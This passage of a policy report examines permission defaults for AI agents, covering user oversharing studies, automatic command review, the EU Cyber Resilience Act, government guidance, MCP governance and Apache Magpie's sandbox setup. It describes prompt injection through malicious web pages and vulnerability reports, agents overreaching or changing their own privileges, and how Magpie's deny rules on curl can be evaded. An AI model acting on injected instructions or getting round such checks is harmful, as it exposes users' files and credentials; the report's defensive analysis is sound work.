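Permission requests can also concern personal information. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people online and removed two for invalid responses. Each participant answered 20 permission questions about an imaginary assistant, five of which included requests for data that the task didn't require. The participants had also said which data they thought each task needed, so the researchers could compare those beliefs with what they shared:

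| | Participant thought the task needed the data | Participant thought it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| **It did** | Shared 89% of the time | Shared 67% of the time |
| **It didn't** | Shared 78% of the time | Shared 38% of the time |

The bottom row shows that people often shared unnecessary data because they misunderstood the task, which a better explanation might prevent. But even when they recognised that the task didn't need the data, they shared it more than a third of the time.

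Oversharing was much more common than withholding necessary data, although participants were cautious about items such as passport details. The study may understate everyday oversharing because Wu and colleagues asked about privacy concerns at the start and warned participants with each question that the assistant might request unnecessary data. However, participants may also have shared more freely because they weren't handing over real information.

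The researchers then trained a system to predict each person's permission choices, so that an agent could ask less often. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time. High-confidence predictions were right 94.4% of the time, but they covered only about a quarter of requests.

A system that accurately predicts a person's permission decisions may still make unsafe ones. If the person overshares, the system may learn to overshare on their behalf. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since people may have clicked "allow" because they were tired or in a hurry.

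### Which default should a project ship?

These studies support using automatic review rather than a prompt for every command in long coding sessions. In Anthropic's study, people missed most dangerous commands, and the prompts also slowed them down. But the result applies to Claude Code's reviewer, and a small local model reviewing commands for OpenClaw might miss far more dangerous commands. OpenClaw's developers would need to test the models people are likely to use before making `auto` mode the default.

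Some decisions still need a person because an automatic reviewer can't always tell what the user wants, such as whether to buy a lounge pass. A personal assistant should therefore ask about optional purchases or messages and let routine steps proceed. Yan's automatic reviewer cut prompts from 18 to 10 this way, and participants still blocked nearly as much overreach, but the experiment was too small to show that the two systems protect equally well. The remaining prompts should explain the consequences of approval in plain language.

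A project could deny agents root access and access to sensitive data by default, since most of the surveyed practitioners said they would never grant either. A narrow opt-out would let the rest grant such access for one task. Blocking all deletion would be harder to justify, because fewer than a quarter of practitioners said they would never allow an agent to delete anything.

Other protections still matter when review is automatic. Yan cites an independent test in which automated permission systems missed some actions they should have stopped. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. None of these experiments compared automatic review with a sandbox, so they can't show which should come first.

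### What a direct experiment would look like

The experiments measured how people respond to a permission system, not whether they would keep it. A more direct test would randomly assign a default and let people change it:

1. Recruit people who are about to install an agent for their own work, and get their consent to occasional test requests.
2. Randomly give each person one of four defaults: no prompts, a prompt for every command, automatic review that asks about doubtful cases, or a sandbox that asks before the agent leaves it.
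3. Let everyone change these settings as they normally would.
4. Over three months, insert a few dangerous-looking requests and some similar but harmless ones. The framework would record the decision without carrying out the dangerous action.
5. Measure how many people keep the default, how many dangerous and harmless requests each group stops, and how much time people spend on prompts.

An experiment comparing defaults should count everyone in the group they started in, even those who change their settings. Suppose one default stops 90% of dangerous requests while it is on, but half its users turn it off and lose all protection, so it stops only 45% overall. A default that stops 60% of dangerous requests but that 90% of users leave on would stop 54%.

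An experiment with four groups would need about 385 people per group, or 1,540 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% of people keeping a default. Comparing every pair of groups would require more people. Dangerous requests would also have to be rare, because people who expect a test every hour may stay unusually alert.

The experiment could separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of getting used to them. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) splits the total effect of a decision aid at a given time into an immediate effect and a habituation effect. To estimate both, researchers could turn prompts on after two months for some of the people who started without them. Comparing this group with people who still had no prompts would show the immediate effect, and comparing it with people who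 had answered prompts from the start would show the habituation effect of those two months.

Assigning people to run without prompts raises an ethical problem. The researchers could limit that group to people already installing OpenClaw, which runs without prompts by default, and require everyone to work on a machine they could do without.

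## Laws, standards and gatekeepers: who could set a common default for agents

Agent projects set their own defaults, and those of Codex and OpenClaw are nearly opposite. A law, a shared technical standard or a gatekeeper could bring defaults closer together, but each would reach only some of the people who decide an agent's settings.

### A legal duty to ship secure defaults

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes closest to a binding rule. It covers software and hardware that can connect to a device or network, which includes practically every agent that people install. Under Annex I, such a product must "be made available on the market with a secure by default configuration", and users must be able to reset it to its original state. A manufacturer may depart from this only by agreement with a business customer, for a product tailor-made for that customer.

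The Act doesn't list secure settings, so manufacturers have to determine them by assessing their product's risks. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission adopted in July, explains that they can't base this assessment on their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. According to Sorena, the Commission's examples of secure defaults include checking certificates and disabling outdated encryption methods. A product sold with Python's unchecked mail connections wouldn't meet that standard, but the examples don't specify what an agent may do without approval.

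The Act could rule out the loosest defaults without standardizing the rest. A company selling an agent that runs every command its model proposes could argue that customers buy it so that it can work unattended. But Annex I also requires manufacturers to limit a product's exposure to attack and reduce the impact of incidents, and prompt injection is a well-known risk. A regulator would probably expect some protection, though a sandbox, a reviewing model or approval prompts might each be enough.

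The secure-default requirement applies from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that then breaks it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. So far, manufacturers' main duty, in force since 11 September 2026, is to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

The Act also exempts products already on the market before December 2027 from the secure-default requirement, unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Orrick explains that a version of a program reaches the market once, when its maker first supplies it, and that later downloads of the same version don't count. A company could therefore release an agent with a loose default in November 2027 and still offer that version years later.

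An update can count as a substantial modification if it increases the security risk. A release that removed approval prompts, as OpenClaw's did in April 2026, might qualify if it came from a company covered by the Act. Even then, according to Orrick, the company wouldn't have to make the rest of an older product comply.

### Who has to comply

The Act applies only to software supplied as part of a commercial activity. A free program can still count as commercial if a company uses it to sell other services or requires personal data in return. Under the Commission's guidance, a donation link or optional paid support doesn't make a free program commercial. But the guidance isn't binding, and the Act's introduction says that charging more for technical support than it costs to provide might do so. A company that gives away a framework and earns its money from support contracts therefore can't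 be certain whether the Act covers the framework.

The Act has a separate category for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a documented security policy, cooperate with regulators and report exploited vulnerabilities in software they help develop. They don't have to ship a secure default, and regulators can't fine them for breaking any part of the Act.

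| Who | Likely position | Must ship a secure default? |
|---|---|---|
| An individual who publishes a free framework and earns nothing from it | Outside the Act | No |
| A foundation that supports a free framework used in commercial products | Steward | No |
| A company that sells an agent for customers to install | Manufacturer | Yes |
| The same company, for its free community version | Steward | No |
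| A company that runs an agent on its own servers, with nothing for customers to install | Usually outside the Act | No |
| A company whose installed app depends on its own remote service | Manufacturer of both | Yes |
| An operator who edits the settings on their own machine | No duties | No |
| A reseller who loosens the settings and sells the result | Possibly a manufacturer | Probably, at least for the part they changed |

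A foundation runs OpenClaw, so the foundation would probably be a steward as long as it doesn't earn money from the program. OpenClaw could then legally keep running commands without approval by default.

A company selling a hosted version could also fall outside the Act if its customers only use the agent through a browser. Another European law, the NIS2 Directive, sets security rules for medium-sized and large cloud providers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law complains that the Commission hasn't resolved how the two laws overlap for remote services. It also says the Commission should have made clear that organisations giving only incidental support to open-source software aren't stewards.

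The Act covers people who modify a product only if they also supply it commercially, so operators who change their own settings have no duties under it. A consultant who sold computers with an unrestricted agent installed might be covered, but someone who shared a free container image with the same settings probably wouldn't be, even though such images helped to undo the secure defaults of Redis and MongoDB. A registry doesn't become responsible for a program merely by hosting it.

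The Act could still influence free frameworks indirectly. A company that builds one into a product it sells must check the framework and make sure the whole product complies. It could ask the framework's developers to tighten the default for everyone, but changing its own copy would be quicker.

Individual European countries can't add their own cybersecurity requirements for products that comply with the Act, although any buyer can demand more. A common European default would therefore be more likely to come from a harmonised standard, a technical document that the Commission asks a standards organisation to write. Manufacturers that follow such a standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The Act also lets the Commission create voluntary security assessments for open-source software, which a free framework could use to show that its defaults are secure.

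### What governments advise

On 1 May, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), announced joint guidance on agents with five other agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) includes a short passage on secure defaults, which recommends settings that make agents "stop and escalate issues to human reviewers in uncertain scenarios".

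The guidance doesn't define what counts as an uncertain scenario. An agent misled by a malicious web page may propose a harmful command without expressing any uncertainty, so this default would work only if something other than the agent decided when to stop.

Other recommendations are easier to turn into settings. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, never give them broad or unrestricted access, and limit them to an approved list of tools and versions. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges. The agencies also warn against checking a permission only once, when a system starts, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. Permanent allow rules carry a similar risk.

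OpenClaw's default conflicts with this advice, but the advice is voluntary. The passage on secure defaults mainly addresses vendors and operators, so an organisation could comply by tightening OpenClaw's settings itself. The guidance is written for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and is unlikely to reach someone installing an agent at home.

In February 2026, the vulnerability platform of China's industry ministry warned that OpenClaw carried a high risk in its default or badly configured state. It told users to check the program's exposure to the internet, its permissions and its stored credentials. In March, China's national computer emergency response team called the default security settings very fragile. It recommended isolating the program, for instance in a container, and installing extensions only from trusted sources. The ministry's platform also advised users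 to give OpenClaw as few permissions as possible and to confirm important actions such as deleting files. These warnings were advice to operators and didn't require the project to change the software it ships.

The American standards agency NIST was at an earlier stage. In the first months of 2026, it asked for comments on securing agents, announced an initiative on agent standards, and consulted on how organisations could identify agents and control their access. Better identification would help a company trace an action to an agent and withdraw that agent's access. But an agent with a verified identity can still run a harmful command, and these documents didn't set a default for approvals or sandboxing. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies.

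### Who governs MCP

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anthropic contributed MCP to it, the payments company Block contributed an agent called Goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a project. The new foundation's board controls its budget and membership, but each project makes its own technical decisions.

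Anyone can propose a change to MCP. The proposal needs a sponsor among the project's maintainers, and a smaller group of core maintainers decides whether to accept it. The core maintainers could require programs to ask their users before any destructive call. But developers don't need permission to write software that uses MCP, and a server can't check whether the program calling it has asked its user. According to the November 2025 specification, the protocol can't enforce its own security principles.

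Even a rule that everyone followed would leave a large gap, because it would cover only tools that agents reach through MCP and not built-in ones such as OpenClaw's shell tool.

A foundation can enforce more through its trademarks. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, also part of the Linux Foundation, lets companies call a product "Certified Kubernetes" only if it passes a set of tests. The Agentic AI Foundation could offer a similar label to agent frameworks that by default require approval before using an unfamiliar tool. Developers could ignore the label and still use MCP, so it would matter only if buyers looked for it.

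### Apache Magpie writes its own rules

The Apache Software Foundation hosts many widely used open-source projects, including Magpie, which makes tools that help maintainers work with agents. *RFC-AI-0002* (Potiuk, 2026) proposed a protected setup for maintainers who handle unpublished vulnerability reports. An attacker could hide instructions in such a report, and an agent with default settings might follow them with full access to the maintainer's files.

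The setup has four main layers:

1. A wrapper starts the agent without the passwords and access keys stored in the user's environment.
2. A sandbox hides the user's home directory from shell commands, apart from the project folder and a short list of other files.
3. Deny rules stop the agent's own file-reading tool, which the sandbox doesn't cover, from opening stored credentials.
4. A person has to confirm actions that other people will see, such as publishing code or commenting on an issue.

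At first, the fourth layer prompted users for confirmation too often. One rule covered every use of GitHub's command-line tool, even commands that only read information. The developers replaced it with narrower rules, but these still couldn't distinguish reading from writing for some requests. According to Potiuk, checking thirty issue trackers could produce a hundred prompts, and the last would get much less attention than the first.

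Magpie's developers then split the work between two commands. The agent may run the first without asking because that command can't change anything, whatever arguments the agent gives it. The second can make changes and needs confirmation each time. This removes many prompts and keeps the important ones, but someone had to write and test the new commands.

Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* still has gaps. Its settings run GitHub's tool outside the sandbox because the tool needs credentials that the sandbox blocks. Its rules against commands such as `curl`, which can send data to a website, are also easy to evade, for example by starting `curl` from another program. Apache Magpie calls these rules "advisory" and relies on a list of permitted network destinations instead.

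Magpie's experience also shows how much work a common default would take. The project maintains separate instructions for Claude Code, Codex, Goose and two other agents because each sets permissions in its own way. Its documents also conflict on whether the setup restricts network access on macOS. Potiuk writes that it doesn't, while Apache Magpie's explanation of the layers describes how it does. The installation guide sensibly has users try several forbidden actions and confirm that they fail.

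The setup is optional, so it isn't yet a secure default even within Apache. Potiuk leaves open whether it should apply to the whole foundation and accepts that projects with only public code may reasonably put it off.

### Possible gatekeepers

**Model providers** can refuse to serve a framework. In January 2026, Anthropic stopped OpenCode and similar tools from using its consumer subscriptions, although that dispute was about how customers paid for the model, not approval settings. Enforcing a secure default would be harder, because a provider can't verify from the text it receives that a framework asks for approval or runs in a sandbox. An operator could also switch to another provider or run an open-weight model at home.

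**Operating system makers** can block an action even after the model has proposed it and the framework has allowed it. macOS includes the tool that Claude Code's sandbox depends on, and prompts the user before a program opens certain personal folders. On Linux, users have to install the sandbox's tools separately. But a program started on a desktop computer can usually do most of what the user can, unless it runs in a sandbox, which is optional. Apple or Microsoft could give agents fewer permissions by default. The system would first have to recognise an agent, which can look like any other script, and the computer's owner could still grant the missing permissions. Linux has no single owner, so each distributor would have to make its own choice.

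**Cloud hosts** can close network ports and choose what goes into their ready-made images. Today those images sometimes loosen defaults, as Ubuntu's cloud images do with sudo. A host that offered an OpenClaw image could turn on the sandbox and `auto` mode for everyone who used it, without waiting for the project to change. A customer could avoid these settings by installing OpenClaw themselves on an empty server. The host would have little control over what the agent did after that.

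**Skill and tool registries** can refuse to list an extension. ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill registry, began scanning skills with the malware service VirusTotal in February 2026 and blocks those it finds malicious. This protects people from some bad skills but doesn't change what OpenClaw lets a skill do. A registry could require authors to declare which files and websites a skill needs, but only the framework could enforce those limits. Operators can also bypass a registry by copying a skill from a website or code repository, whereas most Linux users get nearly all their software from their distribution.

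**Enterprise administrators** have more control than any of these over the people they supervise. They can ban an agent, require it to run in a sandbox or manage its settings centrally, as Garner Health did for Claude Code. An employee could get around these controls by using a personal computer, but might break company rules. Administrators have no power over home users, but large customers can influence what a vendor ships to everyone. If many of them refused to buy agents without a sandbox, vendors would have a good reason to turn one on by default.

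**Insurers** can charge more, refuse cover or exclude certain losses. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A blanket exclusion gives customers no reason to choose one agent setting over another. A lower premium for companies that use a sandbox would give them a reason to use one, but insurers would need evidence that sandboxes reduce claims and a way to check that customers keep them on. Businesses can go without general liability insurance unless a client or lender requires it, and most individuals who run agents don't have it.

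An employer and an operating system maker could enforce a default most firmly, because the agent runs on machines they control or software they write. But a person who rents an empty server and installs a free framework can avoid nearly all these gatekeepers, and some of the exposed OpenClaw gateways probably belong to people who did this.

### Should there be a common default?

Because people use agents for different things, a single list of permissions would be too strict for a personal assistant or too loose for a coding agent. Potiuk faced a version of this problem when he considered running the agent in a virtual machine or container. That would have given the strongest isolation, but he left it out of the basic setup because it would have cut the agent off from the maintainer's editor and credentials.

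A common default could be much narrower than a full list of permissions. For example, every framework could start without root access and require some check before a command affects anything outside the task's own files. One project could use a sandbox for the check, and another could use a reviewing model. Libraries such as LangGraph would have to leave that choice to the developer who adds a shell tool.

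Whoever sets a common default could also choose the wrong design. A rule written in early 2026 might well have required a person to approve every command. By August, Anthropic had reported that its automatic reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. Magpie's developers had a similar experience on a small scale. They originally required one exact version of Claude Code so that they could review every change, but found that this kept users on versions with weaker protections. They now set a minimum version and tell people to install the latest.

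Lawmakers can reduce this danger by requiring a result and leaving the method open, as the Cyber Resilience Act does. But two companies can then both comply and still ship quite different defaults. A more precise standard would make defaults more alike but would need frequent revision. The Act's first formal review isn't due until December 2030, which is a long time for software whose defaults have changed several times in one year.

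Rules would also give more power to whoever enforces them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell both models and agents, so any of them could use a safety rule to shut out a competing framework. Volunteers might struggle to pay for certification that a large company could afford. A free, public test that any project could run on itself would help with both problems. Having a foundation manage the test would also help, but the Agentic AI Foundation wouldn't be fully independent, because some of the same companies founded and fund it.

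OpenClaw's developers object for another reason, which is that they think operators should choose for themselves. This is persuasive when only the operator has anything to lose. But operators can still change a secure default, and those who have never looked at the setting didn't choose the present one either. When other people would bear the losses, an employer or regulator has a good reason to insist on a limit.

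Respecting that choice also requires an opt-out that people can use without giving up the other protections. Potiuk considered blocking every attempt to run a command outside Magpie's sandbox. He rejected the idea because some commands legitimately need to run outside it, and he expected operators to respond to a complete block by switching off the mechanism altogether. Magpie instead shows a bold red warning above the approval prompt and lets the operator decide.
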